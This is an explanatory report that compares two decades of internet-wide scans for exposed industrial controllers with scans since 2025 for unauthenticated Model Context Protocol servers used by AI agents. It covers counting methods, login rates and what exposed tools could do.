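# What Exposed Industrial Control Systems Predict for Internet-Facing AI Agent Tools

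## How a factory controller and an AI agent's tool come to answer strangers

Industrial control systems (ICS) are the computers and networks that run physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers, heating plants and production lines. Many carry out commands from anyone who can reach them over a network. A system is exposed if it can be reached from the public internet, whether or not its owner intended it. Researchers have been finding exposed ICS since at least 2008, and more than 130,000 hosts are still exposed.

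Since 2025, scanners have also found thousands of exposed tool endpoints for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software, and a tool endpoint is a network address where a caller can list that software's functions and run them. Most of these endpoints use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, and many respond without requiring a login. How far the record of exposed industrial controllers can serve as a guide to these endpoints depends first on how the two technologies work and why either would respond to a stranger.

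### The controller

The workhorse of industrial control is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off according to a stored program. A PLC in a pumping station might read the water level in a tank and start a pump when the level drops too low. Engineers once built this kind of logic out of relays wired together by hand. PLCs took the relays' place during the computerisation of industry that began in the 1970s, as Duque Antón, Fraunholz and colleagues recount in *Two Decades of SCADA Exploitation* (2017). (SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition, is the layer from which operators watch and steer equipment at many sites.)

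Controllers need a shared protocol to exchange readings and commands. Modbus, the best known, dates from 1979 and was used by the PLCs of Modicon, now part of Schneider Electric. Siemens has its own protocol, S7, for controllers that often run car plants and packaging lines. BACnet, which the American heating and refrigeration engineers' society developed in 1995, links heating, lighting, door locks and fire detection within a building. The designers of these protocols worried about speed and harsh surroundings. *An Internet-Wide View of ICS Devices* gives the example of the relay that trips a circuit breaker in an electrical substation. It must respond in under four milliseconds, and a late or wrong signal can set off a chain of failures.

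Nobody put much thought into checking who sent a command, because a person had to be inside the plant to put a message on the cable. Duque Antón and colleagues describe a second assumption, that every plant was too idiosyncratic for an intruder to find their way around. In the early 2000s, companies began connecting these networks to the internet so that engineers could maintain machines remotely, adjust them more simply and lose less production time. But the old messages travelled inside the new internet packets much as they had on the cable, and a person no longer had to be inside the plant to send one. Mirian and colleagues write that, for many of these protocols, "merely connecting" is often enough to take complete control of the process.

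Some protocols do specify security features. BACnet's specification includes them, though Mirian and colleagues cite earlier work which found that manufacturers do not implement them. Tridium Fox, another building protocol, has built-in authentication, and the team found more than 26,000 devices using it on the public internet. An exposed device is therefore not always unauthenticated, meaning that it answers requests without checking who sent them. Modbus also has a secure variant, which uses digital certificates on a separate port, according to the Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides*.

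### The agent's tool

The *Architecture overview* of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines three parts. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as the coding assistant Claude Code or the editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers the host something, such as access to the files on a laptop or to the error reports a company keeps with the monitoring service Sentry. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server, so a host with four servers runs four clients.

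Until July 2026, every connection opened with an "initialize" step, in which the client and server exchanged their protocol versions and supported features. The client then sent a tools/list request, the server returned a description of each tool, and the host passed the descriptions to the language model. When the model chose a tool, the client sent a tools/call request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server ran the function and returned the result.

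The maintainers kept the last two steps but retired the initialize exchange in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July, mainly so that operators could spread traffic over many machines without tracking which client was talking to which. Each request now carries its own version and feature information. A client can send a server/discover request for an overview first or go straight to the tools. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, so two generations of server are in use side by side.

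These messages can travel in two ways. Over the local transport, called stdio, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges text with it directly. The server has no network address, so strangers cannot connect to it. Whoever controls the laptop controls the server, much as whoever stood in the plant controlled the cable. Over the other transport, Streamable HTTP, the server runs as an independent web service at a fixed address and can take requests from many clients at once. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports states that messages have the same meaning on both. A developer can therefore move a tool from a laptop to the internet without changing what the tool does, and the move does not add a login to a tool that had none.

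The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends but does not require that servers "implement proper authentication for all connections" and that a server running on someone's own machine accept connections only from that machine. The second recommendation depends on the address the server listens on. A server listening on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from programs on the same computer, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from anyone who can reach any of the computer's network connections. A developer who chooses 0.0.0.0 to get something working on a rented cloud machine with no firewall exposes the tool to the internet.

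Unlike Modbus, which ran on closed wiring for more than twenty years before companies opened their networks to the internet, MCP had a network transport in its first version and did not require a login for it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the omission to MCP's origins as a tool for local integration.

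### One request to each

Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification* (2006) gives an example of a common request, in which a caller reads registers (numbered slots in a device's memory, each holding one number). The request contains a code meaning "read holding registers", the position of the first register, and the number of registers to return. In the example, the caller asks for registers 108 to 110 and receives the values 555, 0 and 100.

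A Modbus device answers a read request with numbers that have no units or labels. Under the standard, each manufacturer decides what a register stands for, so 555 could be a temperature in tenths of a degree or the speed of a motor. Neither read nor write requests have a field for a user name or password, so the device cannot check one. It checks whether it supports the function, whether the address exists and whether the values are in range, and then it acts. To change a register, a caller sends a different function code, the address and the new value, and the device confirms by repeating the message. In plain Modbus, anyone who can read a writable register can usually also overwrite it.

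An MCP caller starts with tools/list, which needs no arguments. In the maintainers' published example, the server lists two tools, a calculator and a weather service. The weather service's entry gives its name, a description ("Get current weather information for any location worldwide"), and the arguments it takes. These are a location (a city, address or coordinates) and a choice of metric, imperial or kelvin units, with metric as the default. The caller can then request the weather in San Francisco in imperial units, and gets back 68°F, partly cloudy, with a light west wind.

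A stranger who reaches a Modbus device can thus do a lot without understanding much. Switching something off at random is easy, but causing a particular effect takes some knowledge of the plant, or a lucky guess from the make and model that some devices report on request. The MCP listing removes that obstacle. Its purpose is to let a language model with no prior knowledge of the server work out which tool to use and how to call it, and it works equally well for an intruder's model.

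The two also differ in what they can affect. A Modbus command affects one device and the equipment it controls, which may be a fan or a town's water supply. An MCP tool can do whatever its author programmed, such as deleting files, querying a database, or using a key held by the server to send messages from an account on another service. The harm is mostly to data and accounts, and its size depends on the tool. The weather service in the example gives a stranger only what a weather website would.

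An MCP server may list its tools to anyone but still require credentials to call them, or pass the call to another service that rejects it. An open listing is therefore good evidence that strangers can use the tools, but only a call would prove it, and it is doubtful whether a researcher should make that call on someone else's server.

### How a scan finds them

An internet-wide scan tries all or most public addresses and records which ones answer in a given protocol. This is feasible for IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, because it allows only about four billion addresses. The scanner first tests whether a port is open. A port is a numbered connection point on a machine, and Modbus conventionally uses number 502. An open port is weak evidence that the machine uses the protocol, since any program can listen there and some machines appear to answer on every port. So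 the scanner then sends a harmless request in the protocol and waits for a reply that only that protocol would produce.

The second stage rules out nearly all hosts. On 19 March 2016, Mirian and colleagues found 3.5 million hosts with port 502 open, and about 23,000 of them, well under 1%, answered in Modbus. Only a fifth of those 23,000 identified themselves when asked. The others replied that they did not support the request, which counted because the reply was itself in Modbus. The researchers read only general system information and never changed the state of a device.

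Small choices in the second stage of a scan can change the totals. An S7 controller responds only if the caller addresses it by the right internal number. To avoid straining the devices, Mirian and colleagues tried only two of six addressing combinations, which they estimated would catch 87% of the controllers. They found 2,798 S7 hosts, while Shodan, a commercial search engine for internet-connected devices, listed 3,828. For Modbus, they found more hosts than Shodan did, 23,419 against 16,922. A difference between totals from two scanners is therefore poor evidence of growth or decline.

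MCP is harder to scan for because it has no port of its own. An MCP server is one web service among hundreds of millions, at whatever path its developer chose. Zhou and colleagues searched Shodan and a similar engine, FOFA, for strings typical of MCP, which gave them 28,715 candidates. They sent each one an initialize request and kept the 7,973 that replied properly. Two researchers examined 100 of those by hand and found one false positive, so nearly all the servers counted are real. But the count leaves out any server that neither search engine had recorded.

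Servers that support only the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol reject an initialize request with an error, according to the compatibility table in the protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026). A scanner that sends only that older request and discards errors will miss all of these servers. If its counts fall after July 2026, the cause may be that servers have upgraded while remaining just as open.

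### What a scan cannot see

A scan returns addresses, which seldom reveal who owns the devices. The ten networks with the most Modbus devices in the 2016 scan all belonged to internet providers, whose customers' names do not normally appear in public records. AT&T, however, registered its business customers individually, so Mirian and colleagues could trace 15 devices to medical and blood donation centres and nine to energy companies. It is nearly as hard to establish what a device is used for. Many of the Modbus devices were generic gateways, and the equipment behind them was unknown. Some hosts were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to record who connects and what they try. The team identified 103 of these, including about 30 of its own, which made up under 0.5% of the Modbus hosts but almost 5% of the S7 hosts.

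A scan also cannot show whether the owner meant the service to be open, but a controller that takes commands from strangers is almost always open by mistake, unless it is a honeypot. Although many owners put controllers online on purpose, to monitor them from home or head office, it is hard to imagine an owner who wanted anyone in the world to be able to write to the registers.

Some agent tools, by contrast, are open by design. A public weather service, for example, may be meant to answer any agent without a login. Zhou and colleagues inspected a random selection of the servers that listed tools without a login, and most turned out to be tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, whose owner had left out authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone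 numbers and home or business addresses. That database and a demonstration server look alike in a scan, so the share of unauthenticated servers, about two in five in that study, is an upper limit on the share that strangers can use against the owner's wishes. The true share could be much lower.

Controllers and agent tools both relied at first on where they ran for their security, and both ended up on a public network where that protection no longer applied. Controllers have remained exposed for close to two decades, despite scans, warnings and actual attacks. Agent tools may follow the same course, with servers left open by mistake staying online for years and new ones replacing those that their owners close. But they may also be secured sooner, because an MCP server is software that its developer can change in an afternoon, and the MCP specification already recommends a login, which Modbus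 had no field for.

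## Repeated scans of industrial devices, 2008 to 2026

Few researchers have counted internet-connected controllers at least twice with the same method, which is necessary to tell whether owners have been taking them off the internet. Many have counted once, and the totals they published from 2011 onwards range from about 8,000 devices to 2.2 million, mostly because their methods differed.

### Search terms and handshakes

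Shodan went online in 2009 and made exposed devices easier to count. It probes internet addresses and stores the replies, so researchers can search the stored text without contacting the devices. Bob Radvanovsky and Jake Brodsky of Infracritical, a group concerned with infrastructure security, used it for Project SHINE. They wrote search terms meant to pick out industrial equipment and collected the matches from 14 April 2012 to 31 January 2014. Infracritical's *Project SHINE (SHodan INtelligence Extraction) Findings Report* (2014) gives a total of about 2.2 million matches.

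The method worked because installers on tight budgets do little more than get a system running. They leave the product's built-in web page, file-transfer service or remote terminal turned on, and the text these return can identify the product. But a match showed only that a reply contained certain words. The searches also matched heating and ventilation equipment, and converters that put almost any device with a serial port on a network. Because matches accumulated over 21 months, a device whose address changed could be counted more than once.

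An earlier list from the same project gives an idea of how much of this was noise. *Thousands Of Industrial Control Systems At Risk* (Hoover, 2013) reported that Radvanovsky and Brodsky worked through about 500,000 suspect addresses with the industrial response team of the US Department of Homeland Security, and ended with about 7,200 (1.4%) that were directly related to control systems in the United States. Some of the addresses they removed must have been control systems elsewhere, because the US government also passed findings to more than 100 other countries, so 1.4% underestimates the share of real control systems. Even if the true share were several times higher, most of the addresses on the list would not have been control systems.

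Mirian and colleagues counted only hosts that answered in an industrial protocol, and found more than 60,000 across five protocols. The gap between open ports and real devices was widest for DNP3, which electricity and water companies use to control remote equipment. About 869,000 hosts had the usual DNP3 port open, but only 515 answered in DNP3.

The team also repeated its scans. Between December 2015 and March 2016, the counts for all five protocols rose, and their sum increased 3.4%, from 67,423 to 69,695. Most of the increase came from Modbus, up 7.1%, and Siemens S7, up 18.7% but by only 441 hosts. The two building protocols, BACnet and Fox, rose by less than 1%. Three months is too short to establish a trend, but both counts used the same method, whereas most later comparisons mix methods.

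### One scanner at a time

In a diary entry for the SANS Internet Storm Center, Kopriva (2024) compared counts of exposed industrial devices from May 2021 and April 2024. In May 2021, Shodan listed 80,800 and Censys, a scanning company, listed 74,200. Shodan's count had been falling, and Kopriva had been slightly optimistic. By April 2024, Shodan listed 111,100 and Censys 106,200, about 30,000 more in each case.

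The Shodan count jumped shortly after the 2021 diary and then hovered around 100,000. A lot of equipment may have come online at once, but the count would follow the same pattern if Shodan had started recognising more devices. Modbus accounts for most of the rise in both engines. Censys also replaced its weekly scan of the 5,000 most common ports with a continuous scan of all 65,000 (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*). Many control systems use unusual ports, so if that change took effect between the two diaries, some of the Censys increase comes from better coverage.

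Bitsight, a company that assesses cyber risk, counts the distinct addresses that respond to its scans each month. In September 2025 its researcher Pedro Umbelino reported in *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* that the count had risen 12% in a year, and warned that it might reach 200,000 within another year. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, found that the count for the same 13 protocols had peaked in January 2025, about eight months before the warning, and stayed near 170,000 for the rest of that year. Umbelino withdrew the forecast but doubted that the new figures were good news.

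Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives an average of about 134,000 industrial hosts worldwide in early 2026, up roughly 4% from about 129,000 in 2024. The full report, which Censys (2026) released on 14 October, has the same total. Citing the full report, Pogorelec (2026) writes in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* that more than 80% of the industrial hosts also run an ordinary service such as a web server or remote login. An intruder may therefore not need the industrial protocol.

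The 4% rise since 2024 is uncertain because it amounts to about 5,000 hosts. A modest difference in how strictly Censys screens each year's data could double it or wipe it out. On 27 August 2026, Censys (2026) removed some hosts from its counts after closer inspection suggested that they were not real industrial devices.

### Why the totals disagree

Kopriva's counts of exposed industrial devices on a single day in April 2024 were 61,700, 106,200, 111,100 and 237,200. The largest came from the Censys label for industrial systems, which Censys also applied to devices that use none of the common industrial protocols. When Kopriva limited the Censys search to hosts using six of those protocols, the count fell to 106,200.

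The smallest figure came from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans for security problems and reports them to network operators. Shadowserver's *Accessible ICS Report* describes a daily probe of every IPv4 address using 19 industrial protocols. The probe covered more protocols than Kopriva's Censys search but found far fewer devices. Modbus accounted for nearly all of the difference, with about 6,300 devices in Shadowserver, 33,036 in Shodan and 54,770 in Censys. The three counts were similar for BACnet. Kopriva does not explain the Modbus gap, but scanners differ in the ports they try, and some networks block the more aggressive scanners.

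**Hosts and services.** A host is a machine at an address, and a service is one program answering on one of its ports. A controller that answers in both Modbus and BACnet counts as one host and two services. In November 2024 Censys (2024) announced more than 145,000 exposed industrial services, which SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reported as 145,000 systems. Censys counted 129,000 hosts that year, as mentioned above.

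Totals from different scans are hard to compare unless the scans cover the same protocols. Bitsight's 2025 report gave a headline figure of 180,000 addresses on 13 protocols. The headline figure in its next report was also about 180,000, but on 15 protocols, because Umbelino had added a power-grid protocol and the software that manages a common brand of backup power supply. The matching totals hid a fall in the count for the original 13 from its peak. Two scans can also cover the same number of protocols but different ones. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) also covered 15 and found 68,243 devices through Shodan. Its list includes a marine navigation standard and leaves out Fox, which together with Modbus makes up about half of Bitsight's total.

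In August 2024, Durumeric and colleagues downloaded four search engines' listings for 20 industrial protocols, then contacted the listed services to see which still answered properly. Their Shodan search for CODESYS, software that runs controllers of many brands, returned 216,000 services, of which they confirmed 2,600. The search matched a port number and the words "operating" and "system", which hundreds of thousands of web servers also return. Across all protocols, they confirmed about 62,000 of about 907,000 services from Shodan and about 141,000 of about 181,000 from Censys.

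The researchers work for Censys, so their ranking of the engines needs independent replication. Their findings also do not discredit Kopriva's count of 111,100, which came from Shodan's own industrial tag rather than keyword searches. But the CODESYS case shows how easily false matches from a keyword search can outnumber a few thousand real controllers, which makes Project SHINE's figure of 2.2 million easier to understand.

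Many controllers in pump houses and substations connect through cellular modems, and mobile networks reassign addresses. Censys finds about 70% of exposed industrial hosts on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has been stable for two and a half years. Suppose 100,000 controllers are online all year and 30,000 of them get a new address each month. A scan on any one day would find 100,000 addresses, but a count of all the addresses seen during the year would reach 430,000 (70,000 plus 12 × 30,000), even though the controllers are the same.

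For this reason, Umbelino compared countries by monthly averages instead of yearly totals. A monthly total still counts some devices twice, which is probably one reason Bitsight's numbers are higher than Censys's. Censys drops a service 72 hours after it stops answering. By contrast, Durumeric and colleagues found records more than three years old in ZoomEye, a Chinese search engine. Across the internet as a whole, only about 10% of the services ZoomEye listed were still live.

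Honeypots, or decoy devices, matter more than the other problems because their share has been changing. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) started from raw Censys data on 17 protocols and found about 150,000 addresses. It then checked for signs of a decoy, such as the signature of known honeypot software, a hosting company's network where one would expect a factory's, or an implausible number of open ports. Some hosts answered in industrial protocols and also posed as Bitcoin nodes and remote-desktop software. The paper classed 15% of the addresses as likely honeypots in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025.

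That same April, Kopriva found that Censys labelled 307 of its 106,200 devices (about 0.3%) as honeypots, and warned that the real number was probably much higher. Rodda and Mavroudis reached a similar view of Shodan's honeypot tags. The tags seem to depend on known signatures, so a new or careful decoy can pass as a real device.

If the total was close to 150,000 on both of Mladenov and colleagues' dates, the number of real devices fell by 12% in nine months, from about 127,500 to 112,500. A third of the suspected honeypots are low-confidence cases, and some may be real controllers. Counting only the more certain ones as honeypots reduces the fall to about 7%. Both figures assume a constant total, so neither is a measurement of decline. But a scanner that screens lightly for honeypots could report a flat count while the number of real devices fell.

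### A trend made by joining

*When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020), whose title refers to malware that took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and routers, cites earlier studies as evidence that the number of exposed devices was growing. It gives about 8,000 devices in 2011, 13,500 in 2014, 60,000 in 2016 and 100,000 at the time of writing. Plotted together, these counts would appear to show very rapid growth.

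The 2014 figure of 13,500 devices comes from Project SHINE, whose overall total of 2.2 million would have put that point more than a hundred times higher. The 2016 figure comes from Mirian and colleagues. The series rises 4.4-fold between those two points, more than doubling each year. But the count in Mirian and colleagues' own repeated scans rose by 3.4% in 14 weeks, which compounds to about 13% a year. At that rate, the 2014 figure would have grown to about 17,000 by 2016. The other 43,000 or so devices in the 2016 figure most likely come from the change in method.

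The totals climbed fastest in years when scanning tools were also improving and more people were using them. Nawrocki, Schmidt and Wählisch (2019), in *Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core*, note that Shodan added industrial protocols in 2012. They also examined records from a network telescope, a large block of unused addresses whose incoming traffic is logged. Almost nobody was scanning for Modbus there until the beginning of 2014, when the number of addresses receiving Modbus probes rose about a thousandfold.

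Joining separate figures into a trend can just as easily produce a decline. Shodan's 111,100 devices in April 2024 and the 68,243 that Rodda and Mavroudis published in 2025 give a fall of 39%, even though both figures come from Shodan. Censys's 145,000 services in late 2024 and its 134,000 hosts in early 2026 give a fall of 8%. Shadowserver's 61,700 in 2024 and Bitsight's 180,000 in 2025 instead give an almost threefold increase in a year.

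The comparisons that keep to one source are much less dramatic:

| Source | What it counts | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirian and colleagues | Hosts completing an exchange, 5 protocols | 67,423 (December 2015) | 69,695 (March 2016) | +3.4% |
| Kopriva, from Shodan | Industrial devices listed | 80,800 (May 2021) | 111,100 (April 2024) | +38% |
| Kopriva, from Censys | Devices on common industrial protocols | 74,200 (May 2021) | 106,200 (April 2024) | +43% |
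| Umbelino | Addresses per month, 13 protocols | Peak (January 2025) | About 170,000 (rest of 2025) | Down from the peak, then flat |
| Censys | Average number of hosts | 129,000 (2024) | 134,000 (early 2026) | +4% |

The two large increases cover the same three years, and in Shodan's data most of the rise came near the start. SecurityWeek found roughly 110,000 devices in Shodan in late 2024, almost the same number Kopriva had found that April. The sources therefore show a plateau or a slow rise since about 2022. The evidence does not show how much of the earlier increase came from new equipment and how much from better scanning.

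### A decade without a general decline

None of these series covers ten years with one fixed method. The nearest substitute is to set Mirian and colleagues' scan of March 2016 beside the services that Durumeric and colleagues confirmed in August 2024. Both teams required a completed exchange in the protocol, and Durumeric and Mirian themselves worked on both papers. For the five protocols that the two studies share, the counts are:

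| Protocol | March 2016 | August 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 23,120 | 42,000 | +82% |
| Fox | 26,535 | 20,000 | −25% |
| BACnet | 16,813 | 13,100 | −22% |
| Siemens S7 | 2,798 | 6,500 | +132% |
| DNP3 | 429 | 1,200 | +180% |
| All five | 69,695 | 82,800 | +19% |

The 19% increase still comes from comparing two different scanners. The 2024 count covered all ports, whereas the 2016 scans covered only each protocol's standard one, and there were probably more honeypots by 2024. Both differences inflate the later figure, so the true change could be close to zero. The Modbus count is especially uncertain, since Kopriva had found 54,770 Modbus devices in Censys only four months earlier.

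The drops in Fox and BACnet are easier to believe, because wider scanning and more decoys should have raised those counts. Unless many more networks now block the scanner, fewer building controllers were exposed in 2024 than in 2016. Because Fox has a login, its drop improves security less than a drop in Modbus would have.

The number of exposed industrial devices did not generally decline over the decade, whichever scanner's data is used, though growth in honeypots could be masking a moderate fall in real devices since 2024. There is much weaker support for the claim that exposure has soared.

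It is harder to say why the total has stayed up. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, summarises the Censys report as showing that vulnerability disclosures and hacking campaigns have done little to reduce exposure. That fairly describes the total, but the total alone cannot show that the campaigns had no effect. Owners may have been disconnecting devices while other companies connected new ones, and the count might have grown faster without the publicity. In some device families, the number exposed did fall after attackers targeted them.

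Nobody knows how many controllers exist, so the share that is exposed could have fallen while the number held steady. Umbelino tried to adjust for this by dividing each country's count by its industrial energy use. On that measure, Portugal, with 1,100 exposures, ranked worse than the United Kingdom, with 2,600. Umbelino calls the measure coarse, and it compares countries without giving the share of controllers exposed in any of them.

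The world total can also stay flat while many devices are being connected and closed off. Censys's count would have risen from 129,000 to 134,000 whether owners had connected 5,000 devices and closed off none, or connected 65,000 and closed off 60,000. Country figures suggest movement in both directions. In 2025, Bitsight's world total barely changed, but exposed Modbus addresses fell by 42% in Belgium and rose by 86% in Portugal between the first and second halves of the year. Umbelino thinks the Belgian pattern is consistent with a deliberate clean-up, but cautions that lost connections, changes to the probes or new honeypots can also change a single country's count. Kopriva similarly found that the US count in Shodan fell while the world count rose by 30,000.

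To separate closures from replacements, a researcher has to recognise the same device in successive scans. Dodson and colleagues did this for more than 10,000 devices over four years, using old Shodan and Censys records. They chose EtherNet/IP, S7 and BACnet because devices on those protocols report details about themselves, sometimes including a serial number. More than 60% of the devices stayed connected at the same address for years, and fewer than 25% ever received a software update. The population in that sample persisted mainly because old devices stayed online, and it grew as the newest models from the major manufacturers were connected.

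The sample was about a tenth of the exposed population at the time, and it favoured devices that are easy to track. It left out Modbus devices, few of which return identifying information. Controllers on mobile connections are also hard to track because their addresses may change between scans. Both kinds could have much higher turnover than the devices in the study, and together they make up a large part of the exposed population.

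The number of devices found by scans could fall even if owners had not secured their systems. Nawrocki and colleagues spent six months examining traffic at a European internet exchange and on a link between Japan and the United States, and found unprotected industrial messages from systems that the scanning projects had missed. A firewall can block scanners and other outsiders while the owner's commands still cross the internet in plain text, where someone on the route can read or alter them.

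## Scans of AI agent tool endpoints since 2025

Security researchers began scanning the internet for MCP servers in 2025, and their counts of live servers range from about 500 to more than 21,000. Most of this variation comes from differences in method, as it does in scans for industrial devices. Only two of the teams counted more than once, each over little more than a week, so the scans are weak evidence of growth. They are better evidence of how many servers require a login, what the tools can do and where they run.

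### From 1,862 servers to 21,000

In July 2025 the security company Knostic reported 1,862 exposed MCP servers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes the search, which began with more than 100 Shodan filters that the team refined after each round of results. A script then sent every candidate the protocol's opening request, tried several common paths if the first attempt failed, and kept only the servers whose replies had the right structure. The team also requested the list of tools from 119 of these servers, and all 119 returned it. Knostic never ran a tool, because a call could cost the owner money or change data.

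Other security companies published counts of the same order of magnitude. TrendAI's *MCP Security* reports 492 servers with neither client authentication nor encryption, and GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* reports more than 2,000 open servers. On 11 December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* reported Bitsight's count of roughly 1,000.

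Cruz explains in *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* that Bitsight tested web endpoints with a telltale hostname or response headers typical of MCP software, trying three standard paths on each. Bitsight's count of 1,000 includes only servers that asked for no authorization and listed all their tools. Neither company's data can support the conclusion that exposure nearly halved in the five months between Knostic's count of 1,862 and Bitsight's.

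Censys began scanning with its own probe on 24 April 2026. By 28 April it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses in 56 countries, according to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. By 6 May it had found more than 21,000 services. This increase of two thirds in eight days mostly reflects the scanner's first pass through the internet.

Censys also found why scanning address by address works better for controllers than for agent tools. About 61.5% of the services responded to requests using the IP address alone. The other 4,823 responded only if the request also included the right hostname, because many web services can share one address and the hostname determines which one replies. A scanner that doesn't know the hostname will miss the server, even if the server is open.

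Zhou and colleagues, who published in May 2026, reported 7,973 live servers. In July, Nicolás Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed only 640, about a thirtieth of what Censys had found two months earlier. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) drew candidates from eleven sources, including public logs of web certificates, code-sharing sites, software package registries, MCP directories and three internet search engines. In each of four runs between 15 and 24 July, Padilla sent an opening request to up to 4,110 candidates and confirmed a server only if it returned a valid result. Padilla calls the total a lower bound.

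Most counts published since 2025 start from directories or source code, so they do not measure how many servers are live on the internet. For example, *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) collected its 10,121 servers from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025, though it describes its analysis as internet-scale.

The larger totals also count some servers more than once. When Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of their servers, they set aside 387 (35%) as duplicates, such as one server reachable under two addresses. Censys found that 42.6% of the services it counted had exactly the same tools as at least one other. One family of 319 services, each named after a local area code, belonged to a "Civic Agent Network". Such copies are separate targets for an intruder, but one mistake in a template could have exposed the whole group, and a single owner could close it.

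### How many answer without a login

The published shares of unauthenticated servers range from 23% to 100%. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, examined MCP servers that organisations had left reachable from the internet and found that about 70% gave their full list of tools to an anonymous caller. Another figure comes from *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), on a personal blog that uses a directory's data.

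| Source | Share | Out of | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic | 100% | 119 servers checked by hand | Listed tools without a login |
| Wiz | About 70% | Exposed servers | Listed tools to an anonymous caller |
| Aleinikov | 53% | 8,774 remote servers in a directory's data | No authentication |
| Zhou and colleagues | 40.55% | 7,973 live servers | Tool interface open without authentication |
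| Padilla, third run | 23% | 464 confirmed servers | Tools callable without any credential |
| Padilla, audited servers | 91.8% | 414 servers | No OAuth |

Chance explains almost none of the difference between Knostic's 100% rate and the lower rate that Zhou and colleagues found. If one in ten of the servers Knostic could have sampled had refused to list its tools, a random sample of 119 would almost certainly have included several that refused. But Knostic's sample included only servers that had answered a handshake without credentials, and a server that answers one anonymous request will usually answer the next. If Zhou and colleagues had kept only servers accessible without credentials, their rate would also have been 100% (3,233 of 3,233).

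For the same reason, Censys publishes no rate. Its probe counts a server only if it completes the handshake, so servers that reject unauthenticated callers at the first request are missing from the data. Of the services it did count, 1,141 (9.1%) listed nothing, and some of these may list their tools only after the caller logs in.

Zhou and colleagues did count servers with logins. Besides the 3,233 open servers, they found 2,428 that used OAuth, the standard by which a user grants a program limited access to an account elsewhere, and 2,312 that used a fixed token or key. Theirs is therefore the best available estimate of the open share of live servers in general. The count would have missed locked servers that answered the first request with an ordinary web error instead of a response in MCP's format, which makes the open share too high. However, 32 of the 1,118 servers they examined closely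 advertised OAuth but required no login. At that rate, fewer than 100 of the OAuth servers were open, and counting them as open would raise the share by about one percentage point.

Padilla's 23% (106 of 464 servers) measures something stricter, whether a stranger could call a tool. Wiz found that about 70% of its exposed servers listed their tools to anyone, but only about 42%, three fifths as many, returned real data when a caller used one. If the same ratio held for Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%, the result would be 24%, close to Padilla's figure. The three populations differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Padilla also drew many candidates from directories and package registries, where developers list servers for other people to use and may be more likely to hand out keys.

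Padilla's 91.8% does not belong in the same comparison because it is the share of audited servers that lacked OAuth, which includes servers protected by a secret key. On that measure, Zhou and colleagues' figure is 69.5%, counting both their open servers and their key-protected ones. Padilla's discussion calls 91.8% the "rate of unauthenticated servers", which, read literally, overstates the paper's own finding fourfold. Padilla has a reason to treat some keys as no protection, since several tokens were empty or easy to guess, but does not say how many.

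Zhou and colleagues tested the OAuth login on 119 of the servers from end to end and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Almost all had problems with dynamic client registration, which lets a new program sign itself up with the login service without a person approving it. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The team could test only about 5% of the servers with OAuth, and it left out 316 that sat behind strict company access controls. The servers it could not reach may be better protected.

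Taking the definitions together, roughly two in five live servers probably list their tools to strangers, and perhaps one in four let strangers run them. A scan that covers only servers that answer strangers will always produce much higher shares.

Wiz attributes some of the missing logins to the age of the software, because nearly all the servers in its study used the original 2024 version of the protocol, which predates the authentication rules added in March 2025. Censys, however, found 89.4% of its services on the March 2025 version. Both results most likely reflect the version each company's scanner proposed. When a connection opens, the client proposes a version and the server normally accepts it if it can. In Cruz's sample exchange, the request and the expected reply both name the 2024 version. If Wiz proposed the 2024 version and Censys the 2025 one, each would have got back the version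 it sent, whatever the age of the software.

### What a stranger could do with the tools

Censys sorted its 12,520 services by matching their tool names against lists of patterns. The largest category covered data. Within it, 1,056 services (8.4%) let callers query a database directly, and many of these advertised that callers could run any command in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases. Another 687 (5.5%) offered control of the computer itself, such as running commands or managing processes. About 90 had a tool whose name plainly means "run a command". One, apparently on somebody's personal laptop, offered a command line and access to the clipboard.

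Only 74 services monitored or controlled smart-home and other connected devices, the group closest to industrial controllers. Nine handled payments. Much of the rest looked harmless, including 388 services that collected news, 411 that mostly served market data, and 69 called "weather". More than half the services matched none of Censys's patterns, so the counts are minimums for each kind of tool and the mix is uncertain.

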